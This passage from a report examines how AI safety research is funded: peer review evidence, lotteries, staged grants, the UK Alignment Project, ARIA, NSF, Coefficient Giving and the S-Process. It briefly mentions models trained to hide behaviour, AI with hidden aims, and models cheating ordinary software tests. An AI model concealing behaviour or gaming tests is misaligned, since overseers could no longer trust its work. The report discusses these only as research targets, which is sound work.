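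Citations are also a limited measure of success. A company might delay a dangerous model because of a safety test that gets few citations, and a popular paper can lead other researchers to work on the wrong problem. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2017) reviewed the wider research in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* and called peer review at best a weak predictor of future performance.

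### Drawing lots near the cutoff

If reviewers can't rank the good applications, a funder could stop asking them to. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers pick out the top 20% and that the NIH then choose among those at random or by its own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already drew lots to award grants in one of its schemes.

Their own results are a reason not to run a lottery across the whole top 20%. Applications with percentiles of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, so a lottery would discard some useful information. The case is stronger for a partial lottery, in which the funder accepts the clearly strong applications, rejects the clearly weak ones and draws lots only among those near the cutoff. The UK Metascience Unit simulated and tried partial lotteries. It concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to call them highly effective,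 though this doesn't mean they do harm.

Lotteries also create a fair comparison between funded and unfunded projects, which matters more for AI safety. Suppose a funder has 20 borderline applications, funds ten at random, and checks on all 20 two years later. If eight of the ten unfunded projects went ahead anyway, the funder has learned that additionality near its cutoff is low, without relying on what applicants say about their other offers. Twenty applications are too few to measure small effects, but a random draw would rarely produce two groups so different that a result this large would be misleading. A funder that repeated the draw every year would soon have a useful sample.

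### Funding people instead of projects

A funder can also back a researcher for several years and let them decide what to work on. The best-known evidence for this approach is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American medical charity, with NIH-funded scientists who had similar records. The institute gives its investigators long appointments, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The NIH expects its grantees to carry out a defined project and apply again after a few years.

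The study gave more weight to the NIH scientists whose earlier careers most resembled those of the Howard Hughes investigators, then compared how each group's work changed. The Howard Hughes investigators published about twice as many papers in the most-cited 1% as the comparison suggested they otherwise would have. They also published more flops, as one would expect from people taking bigger risks.

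This doesn't prove that funding people works better. The institute tries to choose scientists who are about to do their best work, and its selectors may have seen signs of promise that don't appear in publication records. Its investigators also received money, prestige, time and freedom together, so the study can't separate the effect of freedom from the rest. Everyone in both groups was already highly successful, so the result offers little guidance on funding a 24-year-old who has just finished a training programme.

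Li and Agha's data suggest that a funder shouldn't ignore the project either. Among grants that the same panel judged in the same year, a score ten points worse went with 19.6% fewer citations. After accounting for the applicant's publication history, the difference was still 15.2%. So a funder couldn't have got most of the useful information in the scores from a list of past papers.

### Borrowing this evidence for AI safety

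The studies of NIH scores and the Howard Hughes comparison are about biomedicine. The Norwegian study covers many subjects, and the British trial covers one funding call. Researchers have found disagreement between individual reviewers nearly everywhere they have looked for it, so we can expect it in AI safety too. It may well be worse there, because the field's experts differ so much over which approaches are promising.

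The evidence on prediction applies less well to AI safety. Biomedicine has long-established journals and methods that most reviewers accept, and even there, reviewers' scores predict little about how a single grant will turn out. AI safety is a younger field with fewer past successes for reviewers to learn from, so there is no particular reason to expect its reviewers to do better.

Finding enough qualified reviewers is also a practical problem. If a funder receives 60 applications and wants nine opinions on each, it needs 540 reviews. With 40 suitable reviewers, each would have to write 13 or 14. Applicants could instead review nine of each other's proposals, but they have a motive to mark down rivals, and in a small field they will recognise whose proposal they are reading even if the funder removes the names.

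Reviewers who know an applicant may know things that an application wouldn't reveal, such as who did the work on a joint paper. They may also be friends, former colleagues or competitors, and they often share teachers and assumptions, so their mistakes are less independent than the formula requires. Banning everyone with a connection could leave only people who know little about the subject. A better compromise is to have reviewers with close ties supply facts but no scores, and to add reviewers from neighbouring fields such as computer security or statistics. The Norwegian results suggest that generalists would agree with one another at least as much as specialists do, but they don't show which group is right more often.

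### Paying in stages

Reviewers are poor at predicting which good projects will succeed, so a funder can wait for better information before spending most of the money. Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of succeeding. Success would be worth $4 million to the funder, and failure nothing. Paying the full cost upfront has an expected benefit of $800,000, so the funder would lose $200,000 on average.

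Now suppose that the first $200,000 pays for a small experiment which shows whether the idea can work. The funder pays the other $800,000 only if the experiment goes well:

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected benefit | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 million at once | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | −$200,000 |
| Pay in stages; the experiment is always right | $360,000 | $800,000 | +$440,000 |
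| Pay in stages; the experiment is right 80% of the time | $456,000 | $640,000 | +$184,000 |

In the last row, the funder continues in 32% of cases. Half of those are good projects that passed, and half are bad ones that passed by mistake. The option to stop makes a bad grant worthwhile even though the experiment is often wrong. If the experiment were no better than a coin toss, the funder would again expect to lose $200,000.

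The first payment has to fund work that shows whether the idea holds up. A milestone is a result that the grantee and funder agree on in advance as a condition for the next payment, and milestones that are easy to check are often bad choices. "Submit a paper within six months" only tests whether the grantee can write a paper. A better milestone is "Find out whether the method still works when the model has been trained to hide the behaviour", because it tests the idea. A grantee who clearly shows that the method fails has met this milestone. The funder should then stop the project but be willing to pay the same person to try something else. Otherwise, its grantees will learn to avoid experiments that might fail.

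Paying in stages also has drawbacks. A good researcher may not leave a secure job for six months of funding, while someone with fewer options will. If that reduces the chance of success in the last row from 20% to below about 13%, paying in stages loses money as well. The Howard Hughes results also suggest that frequent reviews may push people towards low-risk projects. A sensible compromise is to promise salaries for two or three years and attach the conditions to large separate expenses, such as computing power for a full-scale experiment.

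### Repeating important results

A finished project still needs checking, because its conclusions may be wrong. Replication means another team repeats the work to see whether it gets the same answer. The easiest way to do this in AI research is to rerun the original code, which catches mistakes in the analysis. Writing new code from the published description also shows whether the result depended on details missing from that description. The most useful check for safety is to try the method on a different model, since a technique that works on only one model will soon be out of date.

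A funder should choose which results to have repeated, since repeating everything would be wasteful. The best candidates are results that other researchers are building on or that a company might use to justify releasing a model. When it makes the grant, the funder can reserve some money for outsiders to do the checking and require the original team to share its code and data. For a $1 million grant, 5% would be $50,000. The funder should choose the second team itself, because grantees will tend to suggest friends. If the experiments used a company's unreleased model, the second team will also need access to it, which is much easier to negotiate before the work starts.

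### Looking back at old grants

Few AI safety funders have let an outsider score their past decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund did, for *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021). The fund makes mostly small grants to individuals and young organisations, for AI safety and other work on the far future. It chose grantees quickly and fairly informally. In one of the two rounds that Sempere reviewed, the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 and reopened applications for two weeks, according to its *April 2019* (2019). It then chose 21 grantees by independent votes and discussion.

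Sempere waited at least two years after the grants, searched briefly online for each grantee and sorted 23 grants by outcome:

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. Sempere couldn't judge another six, which had received more than a third of the money, so the true figure could be as high as 74%. At first he took silence as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grantees, he found work that was unpublished or hard to locate. A short final report from every grantee would have resolved much of this uncertainty with almost no effort.

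People who had already done the kind of work they proposed did noticeably better. This supports funding people with a track record, but doing so favours those who can afford to build one without pay. A small first grant is one way to avoid this.

The review has obvious limits. One person did it quickly, and "as expected" depends on what he thought the fund had expected. For example, he rated a $39,000 grant for videos about AI alignment as more successful than expected because average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. He couldn't tell whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors, which was the reason to pay for them. He also left out five of the 28 grants because of possible conflicts of interest, which shows how hard it is to find an outsider in a small field. The fund has changed since 2019, so the results are a poor guide to its grants today.

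Sempere kept his full notes private because a harsh public verdict might hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk. A funder can avoid that problem by grading its staff's forecasts instead of its grantees, as long as each forecast states in advance what would count as success. Someone who gave 20 separate projects a 30% chance each should see about six succeed. If those estimates were right, two or fewer would succeed only about 4% of the time, so that result would be a good reason to trust the person's estimates less. With only five such grants, there is a 17% chance that none succeeds, which is too high for a funder to draw any conclusion from that result.

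## How governments choose alignment projects

Public funders usually publish their rules before they take applications, so outsiders can study how they choose. One of the fullest examples is the Alignment Project, an international fund that Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. The institute is part of a government department but employs its own safety researchers, who wrote the research questions, judged the first applications and coached the finalists.

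### Setting the questions

The UK AI Security Institute wanted ways to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if the systems attempt them, and ways to design systems that don't attempt them at all. *Our priority research areas* splits these two problems into questions for separate disciplines, so that an economist or a psychologist can go straight to the part written in familiar terms. The disciplines are ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most practical. Some have much longer lists of questions than others, which the institute warned mostly reflects what its staff and collaborators had worked on so far.

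Setting questions in advance makes relabelling harder, because applicants have to connect their work to a stated problem. But at a webinar in August 2025, someone pointed out that the two main problems were much broader than the listed questions and asked whether only listed topics would be funded. The institute's officials replied that they wanted proposals to fit the priorities but were open to other innovative ideas. This lets the institute consider good ideas its staff have missed, but it also means that protection against relabelling depends mostly on the people who read the applications.

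Seven outside advisers guide the fund's direction. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley, have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Two more are Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on OpenAI's board. The other three work on theoretical computer science, psychology, and AI at Google DeepMind.

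### Judging the applications

A first application could run to about 1,200 words, of which 500 described the problem, 500 the expected results and 200 the budget. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria:

- **Relevance:** the project addresses the fund's research aims.
- **Feasibility:** the method, timetable and budget are realistic.
- **Innovation:** the idea goes beyond small improvements to existing work.
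- **Actionability:** the project will produce clear results that others can use.
- **Capacity:** the team has the skills, record and resources to finish the work.

Applications had to pass all five criteria, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). In the formula for comparing grants, feasibility and capacity help estimate p, the chance of success, while relevance and actionability help estimate V, the value of success. None of the criteria covers additionality, though applicants had to explain in the budget section why they needed the money. The institute's smaller Challenge Fund is stricter and asks for research that would not otherwise happen, according to the institute's *Grants*. Neither fund lists capability spillover as a criterion. Requiring a pass on every criterion may also exclude projects that will probably fail but that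 nobody else would try.

The institute's researchers, called Research Sponsors, read the first applications and chose a shortlist. Each sponsor then spent several weeks helping finalists improve their plans and budgets. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions. Each of the fund's backers could also score proposals by its own criteria. The institute kept sponsors off the final panel so that they couldn't argue for proposals they had helped write.

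That safeguard came after most of the rejections. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 (*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). At least 94% of the unsuccessful applications were therefore rejected at the first stage, before the independent panel saw any. The published timetable allowed one week for this stage. At half an hour each, reading 800 applications once would take 400 hours, or a full working week for ten people. Having three people read each application would take thirty people.

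### Success rates and average awards

At most 7.5% of applications won funding, but 59% of the shortlisted ones did, so a researcher who reached the shortlist had good reason to spend a month on the full proposal. The winners came from only 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This may be because the best proposals came from those countries or because researchers who already knew the field's vocabulary had an advantage, but outsiders can't tell which without a count of applications by country.

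The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reported that more than £27 million was awarded to more than 60 projects in the first round, an average of about £450,000. The true average may be lower, because in February 2026 the institute and the government had both described £27 million as the total available for alignment research, which could include computing power or money for later projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so the average is a poor guide to what any one team received.

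The institute planned to tell applicants its decisions eight to ten weeks after the 10 September 2025 deadline. It announced the winners on 20 February 2026, more than five months after the deadline, though it may have told applicants sooner.

### What the first round funded

The institute described three of the winning projects in detail. In one, LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Developers will train the checker to act on its own as little as possible, which should give it less opportunity to pursue hidden aims. The system also tracks where web information comes from and how far to trust it.

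Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI. They are modelling how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time. They are also studying what happens when designers can choose what a system remembers and forgets, which no employer can do with human staff.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford want to make training more predictable. Developers train a model with an optimiser, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers. They can't easily predict which of many possible solutions it will reach. Silverstein helped develop an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test how this optimiser works at a larger scale and whether it can steer training towards safer results.

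The Stanford project shows why a funder should ask about spillover. Part of it tests whether a change to the model's design can speed up training and improve performance, which any AI company would want. The safety benefit depends on the other part, which studies whether more predictable training gives developers more control. The grant may still be a good one, but a funder should judge it mainly on the results of that part.

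The LawZero grant has a different problem, because Bengio advises the fund that chose his organisation's project. He may not have taken part in the decision, since the advisers' stated role is to guide research priorities. The institute told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. Publishing who withdrew from which decisions would help, especially in a field where the best-qualified advisers often run the organisations best qualified to do the research.

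### Who could apply, and on what terms

The Alignment Project accepted applications from universities, nonprofits and companies in any country. Nonprofits and universities would normally receive grants, while companies might receive investment in exchange for shares. The lead applicant needed an employment contract covering the whole project, which ruled out most PhD students. The institute said it would usually pair independent researchers with an organisation that could receive the money for them. People without a record of successful work in the field could apply but were less likely to win funding.

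The payment terms favour large institutions. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on its milestones. On a £450,000 project lasting a year, a grantee would have to spend about £37,500 a month before being reimbursed. A university can do this easily, but a new nonprofit with two employees may not be able to. The institute allowed one advance payment in exceptional cases. It also recommended that projects it funded directly last only four to six months, which suits teams that already have staff. Several people at the webinar asked how they could recruit staff in time, and officials agreed that applicants could build recruitment into their timetables.

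About 700 teams were rejected without individual feedback, which only shortlisted applicants received. The institute invited unsuccessful applicants to revise their proposals for later rounds, and in February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer. But according to a later notice on the project's website, the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

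### When the agency has the last word

The institute's first grant programme, the Systemic Safety Grants, offered up to £200,000 per project for research on protecting services such as hospitals, banks and power networks as they adopt AI. It divided the selection work differently. Two national research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the review. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers produced the shortlist and an expert panel assessed it. The institute then chose the winners itself.

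| | Alignment Project | Systemic Safety Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 800 | More than 300 |
| Shortlisted | 101 | 82 |
| Funded | 60 | 20 |
| Highest possible success rate | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Who made the shortlist | The institute's researchers | Outside reviewers |
| Who made the final choice | A selection board, after an independent panel | The institute, after an expert panel |

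In the Systemic Safety Grants, outside reviewers screened out applications first, and the institute chose among the rest. This fits the evidence fairly well, since reviewers are better at spotting weak applications than at ranking strong ones. With 150 reviewers reading six applications each, 300 applications could have had three readers each.

An agency that makes the final choice can also consider the grants as a group. If the four highest-scoring proposals all test the same idea, it can fund one or two and spend the rest of the money on something else. Its staff may know about risks from unpublished tests of new models, which no outside reviewer could take into account. The American health research grants that staff funded despite poor scores did better than expected from their scores.

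Outsiders can't tell good judgement from favouritism. Staff may prefer questions close to their own research, or projects that will please their minister. An applicant rejected at the last stage can't know whether the panel or the agency objected. The institute hasn't said how often its 20 choices differed from the panel's. It could record the panel's ranking and a short reason for each departure from it. After a few years, it could check whether the projects it favoured did better than those it passed over.

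Systemic safety is also a very broad category. The 20 winners include projects on telecom networks, courts, union training and the use of synthetic data in self-driving vehicles. One is titled "Artificial intelligence Enabled Guide for Investment Strategies". It isn't possible to tell from a title whether a project is mainly about safety, but reviewers for such a broad call have the difficult job of distinguishing research on making AI safe from research on using it.

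### A programme director with wide discretion

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) leaves much of the choice to its programme directors, who each set a goal and choose the projects to pursue it. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's total. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to develop AI whose safety could be proved mathematically, at least in a defined setting such as an electricity grid.

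The original plan had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would build tools for describing the world and checking proofs. A single nonprofit would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning that used those tools. Other teams would then apply the results to energy, clinical trials and similar problems. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals for the £18 million award (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). Anyone else could apply by 1 October 2025 (ARIA, 2025).

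ARIA cancelled the award close to that deadline. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose none of the applicants. The officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and Dalrymple and then the chief executive agreed that they should. Each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and he now thought companies would soon develop many of the abilities he had planned to fund.

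This is a clear case of a funder acting on additionality. Dalrymple concluded that d, the chance that others would do the work anyway, had risen sharply, and ARIA kept £18 million that a slower agency might have felt bound to spend. The small first stage also limited ARIA's spending, since it had paid only for proposals. But applicants outside the funded teams lost whatever time they had spent preparing. The decision also depended heavily on one person's forecast, and ARIA had no independent panel to correct him if he was wrong about how soon companies would supply these abilities.

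ARIA dropped the programme's second round of grants for the energy, health and similar applications, though existing projects continued. It had assumed that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, but says this turned out to be false. In May 2026 it published a new plan focused on using AI to write critical software along with proofs that it is secure. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser.

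ARIA will publish its tools for anyone to use, including AI companies. Dalrymple expects companies to train models on them, because a proof checker gives a model feedback that is much harder to cheat than ordinary software tests. He calls this good for everyone, since models that are better at proofs would make the tools more useful. It is also a capability spillover by the definitions used here. The spillover is worth accepting if secure software spreads faster than the hacking skills of the same models.

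ARIA's rules on who can apply are unusually open. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists two independent researchers and a small nonprofit alongside groups at Oxford, Pisa and Tallinn. Under its current call, ARIA accepts applications at any time and reviews them each quarter. Successful teams work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks what they build. ARIA warns that it may fund nobody in a given quarter, which removes the pressure to spend a budget on weak proposals but makes planning harder for applicants.

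### American science and defence agencies

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is a standing agency that funds most areas of university science. In 2023 it opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme on AI systems that stay safe in unfamiliar conditions. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, paid part of the cost, so applicants still relied partly on the field's main private donor.

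The call for proposals had a useful rule against relabelling ordinary AI research as safety research. It excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better ordinary performance, such as higher accuracy on standard tasks. Ren and colleagues proposed almost the same test a year later in their study of safety benchmarks.

NSF normally asks a panel of outside researchers for advice. A programme officer then recommends which projects to fund, and a more senior official has to agree. NSF announced $10.9 million of awards in autumn 2023, about five months after the first deadline, so a permanent agency was no slower than the Alignment Project. Its usual applicants are American universities and research nonprofits. An independent researcher abroad would have little chance, and researchers who already know how to write NSF proposals have an advantage over safety specialists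 who don't.

AI Forge combines NSF's links to universities with the methods of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for ambitious technical projects with a defined purpose. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, is also a partner. A White House plan had called for such a programme in July 2025, a week before the Alignment Project launched, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted.

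Dalrymple thinks an earlier DARPA programme proved that engineers could make software much more secure by checking it mathematically. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, now runs ARIA. The partnership with a testing body could help AI Forge's researchers learn which failures matter in real models.

But AI Forge's grants last only a year. Groups that already have staff and computing power can use that time well, while a professor who has to recruit first may lose half of it. Aiming the programme at universities may also leave out some of the most experienced people. For example, AI control is one of its three topics, and Redwood Research, which did much of the work that established the subject, is a nonprofit, not a university.

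### Joining another country's fund

Canada and Australia each have an AI safety institute with a fairly small budget. Canada's research is split between projects proposed by academics and managed by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, and projects the government directs through its National Research Council. This split gives independent researchers some money that doesn't depend on officials' immediate needs. Both countries' institutes have joined the Alignment Project.

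A small country that joins a larger fund doesn't have to find its own reviewers, and its researchers can compete for much bigger grants. In return, it gives up most of its control over the research questions and the timetable. The Alignment Project lets each backer score proposals by its own criteria, which returns some of that control but also gives more people the chance to object to an unusual project.

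### How public money can go wrong

The choice of design changes which mistakes are likely:

| Programme | Who can apply | Who can say no | Speed | A likely way to waste money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Universities, nonprofits and companies worldwide | Institute staff, an independent panel, a board and individual backers | Over five months from deadline to announcement | Overlooking good ideas in a quick first reading |
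| Systemic Safety Grants | Universities, nonprofits and businesses | Outside reviewers, an expert panel and the institute | Three separate rounds of judging | Funding work that only loosely concerns safety |
| Safeguarded AI | Organisations and individuals | The programme director and ARIA's leaders | Quarterly reviews; can cancel at once | Following one person's mistaken forecast |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Mainly American universities and research nonprofits | A programme officer and a senior official, after outside advice | About five months in the first round | Favouring people who are good at standard academic proposals |
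| AI Forge | University teams | More than one agency | One-year projects | Starting work that teams can't staff in time |

Political priorities can change under any of these designs. In 2025 NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants, in many subjects, that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. The same year the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. Work on hacking and weapons fits the new names easily. Research on how AI treats different social groups may not, even if it is as good as before. A multi-year grant protects researchers only if the government can't easily cancel it.

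Governments also struggle to keep the people who know how to spend the money. The British institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist when the Alignment Project began, has left to run a privately funded institute. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, ARIA's founding chair, resigned after an MP raised concerns about his new job at Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Clifford said he didn't want the job to become a distraction. Stan (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that MPs wanted to know how he had been cleared to hold both positions.

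Clifford's move shows that a public funder needs rules for officials who are leaving as well as those who are joining. For example, an official who starts talking to a company about a job should stop handling any decision that affects that company. The move isn't evidence that Anthropic influenced ARIA's choices, because a chair doesn't usually pick individual grants.

### Whether governments should fund more

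One argument for more public money is that a reliable way to control advanced AI would benefit everyone, including people who paid nothing and companies that compete with the one that adopts it. No single company or donor has a reason to pay for all of that benefit. Governments can also use their own experts to test results on the newest models. The British institute has priority access to those models, which few private foundations can offer.

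Public funds also give researchers another place to apply, which matters most to those whose ideas don't appeal to the main private donor, Open Philanthropy. When the Alignment Project launched with £15 million (about $20 million), Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. That estimate covered only part of Open Philanthropy's technical grants, which have grown quickly since, so government money is now a smaller share of the field's funding than the comparison suggested.

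The first round suggests that the institute could have spent more. If the 41 unfunded finalists had asked for £450,000 each, funding them all would have cost about £18 million. Some presumably failed because their proposals were weak, so this is an upper limit on how much more the institute could have usefully spent on the shortlist. The 800 applications are much weaker evidence of unmet need, because researchers will apply for almost any large new fund and some of the proposals probably had little to do with alignment.

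The opposing argument is that governments don't understand the subject well enough. Antena 3's *Omenirea e într-o cursă contracronometru cu AI* reported that Dalrymple himself told The Guardian that the public sector and AI companies differ in how well they understand the power of coming advances. His own programme shows how hard the subject is. ARIA gave him, a specialist, £59 million and wide freedom, yet AI progressed faster than he expected and overturned two of his plan's three parts. A ministry without such a specialist might have spent all the money before noticing that the plan no longer worked.

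That is a good reason to give public money to agencies that employ researchers and can cancel a failing plan, but it doesn't justify governments staying out. Irving argued at the Alignment Project's launch that alignment research wasn't keeping pace with AI development, and waiting for perfect expertise would widen that gap. But a larger budget would need more experts to manage it. If the institute doubled its grants without adding any Research Sponsors, each sponsor would have twice as many teams to advise.

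The institute can check some of its judgement using the final reports that every grantee must submit, which staff will compare with the agreed results. It could also ask the 41 unfunded finalists what happened to their projects. If most went ahead with other money, the fund should give more weight next time to whether a project needs its money. If most stopped, and independent experts still think several were worth doing, the first round was probably too small.

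## How private funders choose projects

Private funders answer to a few donors and don't have to treat applicants equally or explain a rejection, so they can move much faster than a ministry. The same freedom makes their choices hard to check. They use four main methods: investigation by programme officers, the S-Process, regranting, and open calls or prizes.

### Investigation by programme officers

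A programme officer looks for promising people and organisations, asks them about their plans and recommends a grant for a colleague to approve or reject. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants start this way. An officer who follows one subject for years learns which projects other funders have turned down.

Officers can also help to create new organisations. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders that lists projects Coefficient would like to see. According to Manifund, funding ranges from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for a large organisation.

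Coefficient Giving sped up its decisions in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, is setting up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the institute 12 days after its first conversation about the project.

Besides its forecast of rapid AI progress, Coefficient Giving has practical reasons to hurry. New organisations need time to hire people before they can use a grant well, and Coefficient Giving's own staff are overstretched. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking teams, so to commit $1 billion in 2026, each would have to commit about $23 million on average. Shorter investigations let each person make more grants.

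Whether a longer investigation is worth the wait depends on how good the project looks at the start. Suppose a $10 million grant is worth $20 million to the funder if the project is sound and nothing if it isn't. Three more months of checking would catch half of the unsound projects, but if the results are useful only for the next three years, the delay would reduce the value of the sound ones by about 8%.

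| Chance that the project is sound | Expected gain from deciding now | Expected gain from checking for three months |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $6.0 million | $5.7 million |
| 50% | $0 | $1.7 million |

Coefficient Giving is therefore right to cut the most steps from grants that look clearly good. This is risky because an officer's first impression decides which grants those are, and only one other person has to agree. Tsimerman's ability as a mathematician was easy to confirm. It is harder to tell whether mathematicians new to the field will produce anything useful for safety, and a few more weeks of investigation might not have settled that.

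A mistake would cost far more in the $160 million grant to Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new organisation. The grant is slightly larger than everything Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave in 2025, and more than four times what Britain's Alignment Project awarded to 60 teams. Irving's record as chief scientist of the British institute is good evidence about him, but Resolution has no results of its own yet. A large commitment helps it recruit senior people, but for a grant this size, a second approval from someone outside the team would add little delay and might catch an expensive error.

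Outsiders can't easily check these decisions either. Manifund found that some awards are missing from Coefficient Giving's public database, including those to Resolution, Tsimerman's institute and Redwood Research. A reviewer who relied on the database would miss some of the funder's biggest and fastest decisions.

Coefficient Giving already provides more than half of the field's philanthropic money, and its speed also adds to its influence. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood's new two-year award is worth about $35 million a year, more than half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all 115 grants in its main 2026 round. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in Redwood's research, few other funders could replace that money.

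Researchers seeking grants also have a reason to choose topics they think the largest funder will like. Coefficient Giving reduces the risk of a shared mistake by having one team plan for very rapid AI progress while others allow for slower progress. But all the teams belong to the same organisation and depend mostly on the same two donors.

### How the S-Process divides money

The S-Process lets a donor draw on several people's judgement without handing the decision to any of them. The "S" stands for "simulation". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the main steps:

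1. Each evaluator, whom the fund calls a recommender, draws a curve for each application. The curve states how much one more dollar would be worth after the applicant has already received a given amount.
2. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their curves.
3. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators, stating how much it is worth to let each of them direct another dollar.
4. Software uses both sets of curves to work out the grants.
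5. The donor makes any final adjustments.

In the last calculation, the evaluators take turns giving a little money to whichever applicant they value most at that point, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). Mowshowitz, a writer, has been an evaluator for the fund four times.

Suppose one evaluator has $1 million to divide between two applicants. The value of a further dollar is 10 − 8x for applicant A and 6 − 4x for applicant B, where x is the amount that applicant has already received, in millions. A's first dollar is worth 10 and B's is worth 6, so A gets all the money at first. After $500,000, A's next dollar is also worth 6, so the two applicants share the rest.

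The best division makes their last dollars equally valuable. If A receives a and B receives the remaining 1 − a:

10 − 8a = 6 − 4(1 − a)

This gives a = 2/3, so A gets about $667,000 and B gets about $333,000. The last dollar given to each is worth about 4.67. If one applicant's last dollar were worth more, moving a little money to that applicant would improve the result.

The total value is the area under each curve:

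| Division | Value from A | Value from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to A | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Half each | 4.00 | 2.50 | 6.50 |
| Two thirds to A, one third to B | 4.89 | 1.78 | 6.67 |

The curves show that B should get a share of the money because A's later dollars do less good. An ordinary ranking would put A first and might lead a funder to give it everything. The curves can be useful without being exact, since even an equal split achieves more than 97% of the best total in this example.

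Applicants have a reason to exaggerate how much they could spend. B's original curve reaches zero at $1.5 million. If B persuaded the evaluator that it could use $3 million, the curve might become 6 − 2x, and B's grant would rise to $400,000 even though its first dollar was worth no more than before. An evaluator should therefore ask how the applicant would use each additional amount, not just how much it could spend in total.

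The S-Process can also fund projects that only a few evaluators like. In 2025 the fund recommended about $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and 97% of it came from one of the round's three groups of evaluators. Averaging everyone's scores might have given the institute much less. The fund also uses a simulated evaluator that averages the real ones, giving each equal weight, which can support projects that many people moderately like. This average supplied nearly three quarters of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, another safety nonprofit.

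### Too many applications for the evaluators

The fund received about 200 applications in its main 2026 round, up from around 120 the year before. The organisers asked each evaluator for about 30 hours of work, but one of the six evaluators on the main track complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the required tasks took much longer. One task was to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour and score each for interest, which allowed at most 24 seconds per application.

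The evaluator also said that the software was buggy and that the applications were so long that he read none in full. He and others often used AI summaries instead. Nobody in the process had the job of following an applicant from one year to the next, as a programme officer would.

Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the fund, disputed some of this. It said that evaluators had to skim every application but form opinions on only 50, and that they could divide the detailed work among themselves. Even with only 50 applications, 30 hours would allow 36 minutes for each, and meetings would reduce that. The company also found four cases in which the software had damaged the critic's notes, and offered to help restore them. Mowshowitz thought the specific criticisms were valid but viewed the fund positively overall. He reported spending more than 30 hours on the work, sometimes several times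 more.

More seriously, some curves didn't match what evaluators believed. According to the critic, an experienced colleague's curves initially implied that no applicant could do any good with money beyond $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of them after the critic objected. Another evaluator suspected that he was this colleague and thought the choice had made more sense in context, but he agreed with the rest of the criticism.

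Matching pledges, which are promises to add money when other donors give, made the curves even harder to set. The critic suspected that several evaluators had left the settings for these pledges at their defaults. If so, the software would have calculated precise grants from numbers that did not reflect the evaluators' opinions.

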